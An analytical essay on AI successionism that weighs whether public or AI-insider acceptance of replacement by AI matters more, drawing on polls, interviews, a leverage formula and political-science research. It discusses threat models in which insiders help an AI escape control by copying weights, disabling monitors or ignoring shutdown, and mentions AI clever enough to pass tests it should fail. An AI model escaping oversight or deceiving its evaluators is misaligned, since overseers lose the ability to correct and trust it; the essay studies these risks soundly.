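# Whether the public's or AI insiders' acceptance of replacement by AI matters more

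## The argument about insiders and the reply to it

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the dominant or only intelligent life. The idea has circulated in the technology industry for years. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. People who think the view is dangerous disagree about whose belief in it is most worrying.

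One argument holds that a single engineer at an AI company who would help an AI system escape human control is more dangerous than a hundred million voters who would not mind if it escaped, because nobody can help an AI escape without access to it. The reply is that the voters matter more, because elected governments answer to them and can decide whether to stop a dangerous system.

Some people do hold some of the engineer's opinions. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Vox reports that over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major companies said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit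 would in some sense live on. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and is resigned to AI rule rather than in favor of replacing humans. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it from arriving. People in San Francisco call this handover, meaning that humans survive but deliberately let AI direct their future.

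Neither man said he would help a system escape. Holding an opinion about the cosmos is very different from committing sabotage at work, and the evidence so far shows only the opinions.

Sources differ on how common successionism is. Teslo does not think it is popular. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record about their beliefs, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that "successionist-lite" views are niche, though she has heard them from fairly prominent people. Vox's article describes the view as influential and not fringe. These accounts may all be true, since a view with few supporters can be influential if those supporters are well placed.

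Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" leaves out people who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans" (transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers) to take over from biological humans. A count of successionists in the strict sense will miss these people.

### The case for worrying about insiders

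An insider is someone whose job gives them access to a frontier AI system's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the system), or to its training, deployment or shutdown. Chief executives are insiders too, but they often need separate treatment because they can also change the rules that bind everyone else at the company. The public is everyone without insider access, and it affects AI by voting, protesting, buying and refusing to buy.

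An AI system is misaligned when its aims conflict with its makers' intentions. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies such systems, compares them to human insiders. An employee becomes a risk by misusing authorised access, and an AI may likewise pursue a goal that the organisation never intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on general-purpose AI, uses a wider definition that also covers conflict with the intentions of users, communities or society. The difference matters for successionism because an AI that helped a successionist employee to end human control would be doing what one of its makers wanted, even if it acted against the intentions of society.

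The argument for worrying about insiders first starts with the point that only people with access can copy a model's weights, tamper with its training, switch off a monitor or ignore an order to shut the system down, and only some of them have the skill. A political movement needs many supporters before it changes anything, but one well-placed insider might be enough to release a system that nobody can recall. If AI goes from human ability to far beyond it within weeks, there will be no election in that time, and the people able to act will be those who already have access. Sun told 80,000 Hours that so few people build frontier AI that their personal and idiosyncratic beliefs can be "load bearing" for very big decisions. Insiders are also under the most pressure to find successionism attractive. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that someone who knows the case for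 AI risk and builds AI anyway lives with a painful tension, that a story in which replacement is good or inevitable relieves it, and that the story's pull grows stronger the closer a person is to the work.

That is a serious argument, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that somebody might direct an AI to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be better. It also says that nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system that way.

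Sun's own examples support a somewhat different worry, that the convictions of a few founders and leaders can openly steer a technology. Vint Cerf and the other designers of the early internet believed that networks should connect across borders, and they built it on open protocols. Luke Nosek, an investor, put money into DeepMind early because he believed human-level AI was possible, when other investors thought the idea was crazy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has declined on principle to sell to Chinese companies, despite the commercial incentive. But Nosek was never an insider in the sense above, Amodei is an executive, and none of them had to get past a colleague or a security measure. Their cases are therefore weaker evidence about what an engineer could do in secret.

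The insider argument contains two fears. The first is sabotage, in which one person lets an AI system out. The second is steering, in which people who care little whether humans stay in charge make many ordinary, authorised decisions over time about what to build and whom to hire. Requiring a second signature on sensitive actions might prevent sabotage but would do very little about steering, because everyone whose signature is required may think alike.

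### The reply in five premises

Nobody seems to have made the reply in full. People make parts of it, usually in the course of arguing about something else. Reconstructed from those parts, it has five premises:

1. Many members of the public accept replacement by AI, or could come to accept it.
2. Public opinion shapes elections and the laws that govern AI.
3. Public opinion sets the political room for a halt, meaning a decision to stop the training, deployment or running of an AI system or of a whole class of systems.
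4. Multi-party control, a rule that a sensitive action needs the consent of two or more people, shrinks what any one insider can do.
5. The routes to catastrophe that run through public decisions are likely enough to outweigh the rest.

In this dispute, "catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. If all five premises are true, the public's acceptance matters more than the insiders'.

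Surveys can help settle whether many people accept replacement. The premise that many do looks weak as a description of the present. Vox says flatly that most people are not okay with human extinction. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and they did not find them desirable. But acceptance is broader than approval. It includes any attitude that leads people not to resist, even resignation, and someone who hates the idea of handover but thinks it inevitable may resist no more than an enthusiast does.

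The words "could come to" leave more room. Kulveit's account starts with the builders, but anyone can feel several of the tensions he lists: grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. These may get worse as AI improves. He adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves, usually in softer forms such as talk of partnership between humans and machines. A commenter on the post replied that one could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement. The objection is fair as far as it goes. Explaining why an idea is comforting does not establish how many people will end up believing it.

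Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also think an ideology of leaving humanity's goal-setting to AI may soon gain traction. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, handover is a loss of control even if the AI supplies everything people want, because people no longer decide what to want from it. They also describe a route to handover that needs no ideology. Companies increasingly take their stated objectives from AI-generated strategic plans, and a company's formal goals can drift from what its people value without anyone making a clearly wrong decision. A whole society might drift into accepting handover in the same way.

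The premises about law, a halt and shared consent describe how institutions turn views into outcomes, whatever those views are. Testing them therefore requires the record of elections, bills, shutdowns and security practice rather than a poll.

Sun's evidence on elections and law supports both sides. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, policymakers went from dismissing AI models as mere mimics to scrambling for ideas between her trips to Washington in February and March 2026, because their constituents were worried. In the same conversation, Sun said that normal people have no leverage. She said that they know nobody at an AI lab, that policy action has been extremely limited, and that they protest against data centres because they seem to have no other lever. Both observations could easily be correct, since worried constituents can get a legislator's attention within weeks, but a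 statute takes much longer and faces opposition from people who are paid to stop it. The attention has certainly grown since. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. The article also described this as a live question for lawmakers and investors.

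Fewer people openly defend the premise about a halt, but the reasoning is simple. Stopping a frontier system would cost a great deal of money, take a useful product away from its users and perhaps give a rival country the lead. An elected government can accept these losses if enough voters think the alternative is worse, but voters who do not mind replacement give it no reason to try. The closest point in Sun's interview is her complaint that safety policy is very hard to advance when people cannot agree even that humans should stay in control of their governments. She was talking about influential people in the AI world, so the reply needs separate evidence to extend her point to electorates.

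There is little documentary support for shared consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the published safety frameworks of about a dozen companies. The framework from the technology company G42 includes "multi-party access controls" among the safeguards for the third of its four risk levels. This shows that the company has considered the measure, but not that staff follow it, and the report notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited. The reasoning is still sound, because if copying the weights takes two people, a lone successionist has to find a willing partner or deceive someone. How much that helps depends on how the willing people are spread through the staff and on whether an executive can waive the rule.

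Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Someone could accept the other premises, including that voters shape the law and that requiring a second signature stops a lone saboteur, and still think that catastrophe will most likely happen in a way voters can't influence. The last premise combines a forecast of how AI will develop with a view of which institutions will still work while it does. The reply fails without this estimate, which none of the people cited above defends.

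The other premises depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Even if hardly anyone accepts replacement or ever will, public opinion could still shape AI law and make a halt possible. It would then act as a brake, and the practical advice would change from "talk the public out of successionism" to "make sure the public's refusal gets counted". A poll that refutes the premise about acceptance therefore leaves the premises about law and a halt intact. It does weaken the original conclusion, which was about the danger of the public's acceptance, but how much depends on what "matters more" means.

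### What it means for one group to matter more

Leverage is how much a person or group could change the outcome by acting on their view. To compare two groups, imagine a realistic shift in the share of each that accepts replacement, and ask what the shift would do to the risk of catastrophe. The answer will differ from one possible future to another, so it has to be weighted by how likely each future is:

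W(g) = Σ p(s) × Δ(g, s)

Here *s* runs over the scenarios, which must not overlap and must together cover all the possibilities. *p(s)* is the probability of a scenario, and Δ(g, s) is how much a realistic shift in the views of group *g* would change the probability of catastrophe in that scenario. The decisive population is the group with the larger total, W(g). The reply to the insider argument is that W(public) is greater than W(insiders).

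Suppose a lab builds a vastly superhuman system in secret within weeks. In this scenario, a realistic shift toward accepting replacement adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if it occurs among insiders and 0.1 if it occurs among the public (all numbers here are invented for illustration). If progress instead takes years and everyone can watch, the shift among insiders adds 0.2 points and the shift among the public adds 1.

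| Probability of the fast, closed scenario | Insiders' total (points) | Public's total (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Two people could agree on every estimate of leverage and still disagree about whose acceptance matters more, because one of them thinks the fast scenario is somewhat more likely. Much of the actual dispute probably comes from this difference, so the participants would do better to argue about the speed of AI progress than about the morals of engineers.

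The word "realistic" also creates difficulties. The formula measures the effect of a realistic change, so a group with enormous power can score low if nothing is likely to move it. If nine in ten voters oppose replacement and would keep opposing it through anything plausible, the public's total may be small even though its opposition is what keeps everyone alive. Insiders present a threshold problem. Where one willing saboteur is enough, the first one creates the danger and an eleventh adds very little. Someone who believes that every large lab already employs a few such people should therefore expect less from persuading the rest and more from security measures.

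The measure also does not require anyone to think replacement is bad. A successionist could use the same sum to decide whom to persuade, but would hope for the opposite result.

Which group's acceptance of replacement matters more is easy to confuse with which group accepts it more often. When the former congressman Brad Carson told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella answered that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. If successionists really are many times more common in such rooms than outside them, that affects what shift in opinion is realistic, but it doesn't settle which group matters more. That also depends on how much influence each group has over the decision.

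The other question is who deserves more blame. An engineer who deliberately releases a dangerous system has done something far worse than a voter who is indifferent to the news. Some people building AI accept this in a general way. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said in an interview that Teslo quotes, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." That anger may be justified, but a hundred million indifferent voters could still raise the risk more than one engineer does, even though each of them deserves hardly any blame.

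## What counts as accepting replacement, and how many people do

"Acceptance" covers different attitudes, and a test of whether many ordinary people accept replacement has to separate them first. For example, an enthusiast and a resigned opponent would give opposite answers if a pollster asked whether they approved of replacement, but neither would do anything to stop it.

### Five attitudes

Wanting replacement means believing that the world would be better if AI took humanity's place, even if humans died out. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humanity a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for the main system. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against the moral outlook of many AI company employees, describes utilitarian and accelerationist routes to this view. Utilitarians want the largest possible total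 of wellbeing, regardless of whose it is. If AIs could get more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, a strict utilitarian might give the AIs all of it. Accelerationists want intelligence to grow and regard AI as the next winner of evolution. The essay places Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, among them. He has said he thinks human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back.

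Someone who approves of handover thinks it would be a good outcome. A resigned person wants neither replacement nor handover but expects one of them anyway. Moral concern for AI systems is the belief that an AI could be wronged, for instance by being made to suffer, and on its own it implies nothing about who should run the world. Indifferent people have no preference, either because the subject has never come up or because they have heard the arguments and don't care.

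These attitudes should lead to different behaviour when somebody proposes to halt a dangerous system:

| Attitude | What the person would prefer | Likely response to a proposed halt |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting replacement | A world that belongs to AI | Opposes it |
| Approving of handover | Humans alive, AI in charge | Depends on whether they trust this AI |
| Resignation | Humans in charge | Supports it in principle, does little because they expect it to fail |
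| Moral concern for AI | Decent treatment of AI, whoever is in charge | Could go either way |
| Indifference | Nothing in particular | Goes along with whatever happens |

The reply requires only that people not resist. By that standard, people who want replacement or are indifferent to it count as accepting it, and people who are resigned to it usually do. People who approve of a handover count if they trust the AI in question. People with moral concern for AI count only if that concern makes them unwilling to switch a system off.

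Moral concern is also the attitude most easily mistaken for successionism in surveys. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. Those figures add up to 107%, so if both are right, at least 7% of adults held both opinions. The real overlap is probably larger, since there is no reason to expect it to be the smallest possible. The two opinions are consistent, because a person may believe that a sentient machine would have claims on us and oppose building one for that reason. The same person could also be among the 63% who wanted to ban AI smarter than humans, so it would be wrong to treat their support for AI rights as partial acceptance of replacement.

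The engineer whom Teslo met in San Francisco is harder to classify. He did not prefer handover, but he told her that it was still much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. He is resigned to the arrival of superintelligence, and he builds the technology himself. He would count as an opponent of handover in a survey of what people want, but as something like a supporter in a survey of what they expect. Unlike an enthusiast, he could change his behaviour in response to evidence. If somebody convinced him that governments could stop superintelligence, he might want them to, whereas a person who wants replacement would be dismayed.

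Some people are impartial between humans and AIs in the long run but not in the short run. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a future dominated by biological humans to one dominated by AIs. Its writer also thinks that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive when it happened. Someone with these views might accept a replacement that took centuries and harmed nobody, but would presumably fight one that began with a massacre. Their answer to whether "replacement" is acceptable would be hard to interpret unless the question specified which kind.

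The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise on the border between replacement and handover, in which digital minds with an enormous capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Nobody has to die, but the arrangement is successionist as this debate uses the word, because AI would replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligent life. AI Frontiers treats the small human share as a sign of utilitarians' priorities. A defender could answer that one ten-thousandth of the reachable universe is vastly more than humans have now. Both points are correct, and a person could accept the deal as easily from wanting more resources for humanity as from devotion to AI.

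Other people want transformed humans, rather than AIs, to inherit the world. Torres complains that the word "successionism" obscures this group, and divides its members by what they expect to happen to everyone else. On the "coexistence view", ordinary humans live on alongside posthumans, while on the "replacement view" they disappear. Torres thinks coexistence could not last, because ordinary humans would be useless to their successors and would use resources the successors wanted. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who does not appear to want AI to displace people but has argued that they must merge with machines to survive.

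The complaint about the word is fair, because someone who hopes to upload their mind to a computer can honestly tell a pollster that AI should not replace humanity. But Torres also concludes that the wish for posthumans would lead to the end of ordinary humans, which is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. Someone who sincerely expects the two to coexist has not accepted replacement, even if that expectation proves to be a terrible mistake, so it makes sense to count these people separately.

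### The case for handover

Handover has more respectable support than extinction does. Within three weeks of moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She discusses "Against Against Handover", a 2026 essay by the widely read blogger Scott Alexander, which describes several versions of the idea. As she understands him, he favours the version he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, meaning it had the aims they intended, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He asks why people should not simply tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

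If an AI really shares our aims and understands the world far better than we do, we will probably get less of what we want each time we overrule it. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher quoted by AI Frontiers, thinks philosophically reflective AIs are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly, and that handing control to them therefore improves the odds of a nearly ideal world. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But he is comparing AI takeover with one person ruling the world, which does little to show that AI should take over from a democracy.

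Nearly everything depends on the condition that people first satisfy themselves about the AI, which Teslo doubts they could ever do. An AI clever enough to run the world may also be clever enough to pass tests it should fail, and after a handover to a godlike system, nobody could correct a mistake. She also asks where most of humanity would get to consent. In practice, insiders or evaluators whom the companies let in would do the testing, and the public would have to take their word for it. Widespread approval of handover would therefore give insiders more influence, because voters who accept the principle leave the decisive judgement to whoever tests the AI.

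Alexander's condition also makes him a poor fit for the worst fears in the reply, since someone who would hand power only to an AI that had earned it has good reason to stop one that hadn't. The danger is that people will drop the condition. The engineer in Teslo's account made his prediction without one and could only hope that the AI would be kind.

### Why replacement could become an attractive belief

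In his October 2025 account of successionism, Kulveit mostly discusses why the idea might spread and says little about whether it is right. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and adjusts its model of the world when its predictions are wrong. Ideas are parts of that model. Many spread because they predict well, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. But two ideas in the same head can contradict each other. People feel the conflict as cognitive dissonance, and an idea that relieves it can spread for that reason alone, even if it is false.

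Such an idea can emerge without anyone designing it, as people combine parts of older ideas, repeat the results, and pass on whatever best eases the tension. Kulveit lists existing ideas they can draw on. Some disparage humanity, which makes losing it less sad. Others raise the moral standing of AI, so that replacement seems generous. Stories about the inevitable course of history make defeat seem destined and relieve everyone of blame. He also includes ideas from Nietzsche and the Italian fascists, which he thinks people no longer recognise because popular culture has reduced fascism to cartoon villainy.

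The account explains why people under strain would welcome some comforting story, but it does much less to explain why they would choose successionism. Kulveit mentions easier ways to cope for someone who builds AI and fears it, such as believing that the good guys had better get there first or that the risk isn't so high. He considers successionism a less common result. Members of the public can cope even more easily by thinking about something else. Most people deal with the knowledge that they will die in roughly this way, and very few come to welcome death. Since Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AI development, his theory gives more reason to expect successionism inside the labs than outside them, where the theory fits resignation better.

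Chatbots could change this, because they reach people who feel no such tension. Kulveit thinks commercial assistants are under pressure to seem harmless, and companies often instruct them to deny being conscious. Less supervised AI characters do well by getting time, money and protection from their users, and claiming to be conscious helps them do so. He does not claim to know which pressure will be stronger.

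Some readers objected that Kulveit had explained the belief away without considering that arguments might have persuaded people of it. He replied that he does not think most ideas spread by relieving dissonance. Successionism interests him because it predicts nothing, solves no practical problem, and has almost no support from philosophers in the forms he discusses, so he doubts that argument accounts for much of its appeal. His point about philosophers is weaker than it sounds, since Shulman and Bostrom come fairly close to the view in a careful paper. Kulveit's account can be tested, because if he is right, acceptance should rise as AI gets more powerful, and fastest near the labs.

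### What Americans have told pollsters

In September 2026 several organisations polled Americans about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers human survival and the pace of development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published in October, reports a poll by the news agency Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) gives the results.

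| Survey | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
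| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | End of September 2026; 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Same survey | Control humans would keep over it | 61% little or none |
| Anthis and colleagues | 2023; two samples of 1,169 and 1,099 US adults | Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% support |

These polls suggest that few Americans want AI to replace humanity. Anyone who did would be unlikely to say they were concerned about it, so they should be among the 25% who told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Most of that group presumably just doubt that AI could do it. Only 8% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly, and only 9% in Quinnipiac's opposed making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from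 the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and want to slow development but not stop it.

Approval of handover looks uncommon too. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because someone like Alexander could give that answer today and still want to hand power to a proven AI later.

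Bryson Gillette's questions are more relevant to the reply, because the firm asked the same voters what they expected and what they opposed. If 61% thought humans would keep little or no control and 58% opposed building superintelligent AI, then at least 3% of voters expected to lose control and did not oppose building it. The figure could be as high as 42%, if everyone who did not oppose building it expected to lose control. These people did not necessarily approve of losing control, since many who did not oppose building it may have had no opinion. But the reply is about their acceptance, so a breakdown showing how many there were would be more useful than either overall percentage.

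Resignation is the hardest attitude to find in these results, because pollsters mostly ask what companies or governments *should* do, and someone who believes that nobody can stop AI may still say that somebody should. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the film *The Terminator* and worried most about losing his job, but he also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, thought that AI would keep progressing once it had started, and its speed did not really bother her. Two interviews cannot show how common such feelings are, but they do show that a person can be both alarmed and passive. If a poll asked Theusch about the pace of AI, his answer would reveal only his alarm.

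None of the questions described here is about whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The Blue Rose Research poll about visions of an AI utopia, which Americans found undesirable, comes closer than most, but people can dislike Silicon Valley's picture of the good life without objecting to replacement. Concern about survival depends on both how likely a person thinks extinction is and how much they would mind it. The wish for slower development combines fears about jobs, crime, children and control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. Much of the public's caution may therefore have nothing to do with replacement. If companies made AI difficult to misuse and governments protected people's incomes, some of the opposition might disappear, leaving the public more willing to accept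 handover than the 2026 figures suggest.

Wording also matters a lot. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, defined to include both perceptions and feelings. When asked whether governments should ban its development outright, 31% agreed and 41% disagreed. A year earlier, 69% in the survey by Anthis and colleagues had supported banning sentient AI. The questions were almost the same and both samples were nationally representative, yet support was less than half as high in the later survey. American opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More probably, many people have no settled view and respond to the phrasing. A poll about replacement could easily have the same problem, especially if it did not specify whether humans would survive, whether they had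 agreed to be replaced, and what the AIs would be like. It would also need to ask separately what people want, what they expect, and what they would do if someone proposed a halt.

The limited evidence on change over time does not support the idea that the public is drifting toward acceptance. Anthis and colleagues surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked a new sample the same questions in spring 2023. Americans had become readier to see minds in AI and more concerned for its welfare, but also felt more threatened by it and were more opposed to building digital minds. Support for legal rights hardly moved, from 37.2% to 38%. In 2026 Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Young people are not obviously more accepting either, since people under 30 expressed more concern to AP-NORC than people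 over 60 did. Kulveit's theory could still be right, because it leaves room for the public to find other comforts, but the trend so far goes against the expectation that ordinary people will be converted in large numbers.

The reply's premise is wrong about Americans in 2026 if accepting replacement means approving of it, but it may well be right if accepting means not resisting. The best available figures on not resisting are consistent with almost any share from a tiny minority to two-fifths of voters. All of these surveys were of Americans, and a halt may depend on what people think in other countries that build AI.

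### How common the view is among insiders

The evidence on insiders consists of anecdotes, guesses and one survey on a related question. The most vivid anecdotes come from Faggella's "Worthy Successor" events. Vox reported that his New York symposium attracted lab employees and people from think tanks that directly shape US government AI policy, and that the audience applauded his talk loudly. An earlier event, held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, drew about 100 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025).

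These events show that successionism has an audience near the people who build AI, but not how large that audience is. An event about replacing humanity attracts people who find the idea interesting, so counting successionists there would overstate how common they are. Attendance also doesn't imply agreement, since Carson came to argue against the premise. Even the people who agreed may have agreed to different things. In a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted from Wired, Faggella describes a worthy successor as an intelligence that people would gladly prefer to humanity for determining the future path of life. Someone who supports a handover but wants every living human to die of old age could accept that definition.

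People who follow the industry give estimates that are hard to reconcile. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, thinks that few people believe humans should make way for AI, but that those who do hold positions of great influence. *Why I am not a successionist* reports its writer's impression that a large fraction of the AI safety and alignment community, which works on keeping AI under control or giving it good aims, endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. If that is correct, it ought to worry anyone relying on safety staff to object, although the condition that the AI must be aligned would rule out most of the systems those staff are trying to guard against.

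The most often repeated figure is that 5 to 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction. It probably comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whose estimates AI Frontiers quotes. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better off. These are separate estimates for separate reasons, not the two ends of a range. The total is 10% if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, and 15% if nobody belongs to both.

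AI Frontiers gives no method for either figure. "AI professionals" could mean a few thousand people at the leading labs or a far larger group who have never worked on a frontier model. Being "comfortable with" extinction could describe a conviction, a mood or a casual remark. The estimates are best treated as one well-connected person's guess, which is some evidence, though weak.

Measuring how many insiders accept replacement would be difficult because they have reasons to keep quiet. Michael Druggan posted accelerationist opinions on X while working at xAI, and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of what he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy". Colleagues who agreed with him probably concluded that saying so could put their jobs at risk. A company survey might therefore undercount successionists, while a journalist reporting from a successionist party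 might overestimate how common they are.

Dreksler and colleagues offer firmer ground, although they studied a different subject. Alongside their sample of the public, they put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The groups largely agreed about what is coming. The median researcher put the chance of AI having subjective experience by 2100 at 70%, and the median member of the public put it at 60%. They differed much more about whether to build it:

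| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without experience | 46% agree, 25% disagree | 59% agree, 14% disagree |
| It should have computing rights, such as access to energy and self-development | 35% agree | 49% agree |

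The researchers were much more willing than the public to create such minds, but less willing to give them energy and room to develop. Their permissiveness therefore does not seem to come from unusual concern for machines, which would be the motive if they were mostly the utilitarians AI Frontiers describes. It could come from professional confidence, a dislike of bans, or habit, but the survey data don't show which. Each respondent also saw only half of the statements about development and risk, so the first two rows rest on roughly 290 researchers and 410 members of the public. Many published researchers are academics with no access to frontier systems, and many people who do have access never publish. The answers date from May 2024, when AI was far weaker. Still, the survey compares the two groups directly, and the researchers were less cautious than the public.

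The true share of successionists matters much more if the fear is that insiders will steer a company than if it is that they will sabotage it. At a company with 2,000 employees, 1% is 20 people and 10% is 200. Two hundred people can influence a workplace's culture and 20 probably can't, but one may be enough for sabotage. However, Critch was estimating how many people could accept the end of humanity, and most of them may be no more inclined to bring it about than Theusch is to stop it.

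## How public opinion reaches elections and AI law

Few Americans approve of replacement by AI, though many more might put up with it. The reply works only if those attitudes affect the law. Political scientists have studied for decades how much ordinary voters' opinions affect the law on any subject, and they still disagree.

### From opinion to policy

The most familiar way for voters to change AI law is to vote officials out. For this to work, voters must know that the candidates differ on AI, care enough about the difference to switch sides or turn out, and live where the race is close. The winners must then form a majority, agree on a bill and get a president or governor to sign it.

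Officials can also change course to avoid losing an election. A senator who expects to lose her seat if she votes for the industry may vote the other way and keep it. James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, tracked how liberal American opinion and policy were over several decades. They found that policy followed opinion both because elections replaced officials and because sitting officials adjusted in anticipation. Anticipation is harder to detect than defeat, because if every official adjusts in time, nobody loses an election over the issue.

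Opinion also reacts to policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared voters to the device that calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm. His model is:

R = P* − P

P* is how much of a policy people want, P is how much they have, and R is how much more they would like. Pollsters usually measure R by asking whether the government should do more or less. Using American surveys about public spending, Wlezien found that people's wish for more defence spending fell when defence spending rose, and that social programmes followed a similar pattern. If politicians adjust P in response to R, policy can stay close to what people want even though hardly anyone knows the actual budget.

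The model makes future AI polls harder to interpret. Suppose Congress passed strict rules for frontier AI, and a year later only half as many Americans wanted more regulation. The rules might have raised P enough to satisfy people. But R would fall just as far if P* had dropped because people had become resigned to AI running things, and a poll that asked only whether regulation should be tighter would show the same result in both cases. The model also works only if people notice what the government does, and they are more likely to notice a war than a reporting deadline for AI developers.

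Ballot measures let voters pass a rule or veto a project directly, so lobbyists have no legislator to persuade. Companies can still buy advertising or build somewhere else.

### Why voters may not get what they want

The best-known evidence against the premise comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about specific proposed changes to national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether it happened within four years. The average citizen's preferences alone predicted the outcome moderately well. Once the model also included affluent citizens and interest groups, the average citizen's apparent influence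 fell almost to zero, while that of the affluent and the interest groups remained substantial.

It is hard to tell from this result whose wishes the government followed, because people with middle and high incomes mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the groups' preferences diverge, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle.

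Gilens and Page reply that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not influence. The argument over acceptance depends on this difference, even if an ordinary voter might not care about it for most purposes. The reply to the insider argument is that the law would change if the public changed its mind. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans could become entirely resigned to AI rule and the law would not change, provided affluent Americans and organised groups still objected.

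Another of their findings, which is less disputed, is that government policy tends to stay as it is. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This helps AI companies, because restraining them usually takes a new law and they can keep building without one.

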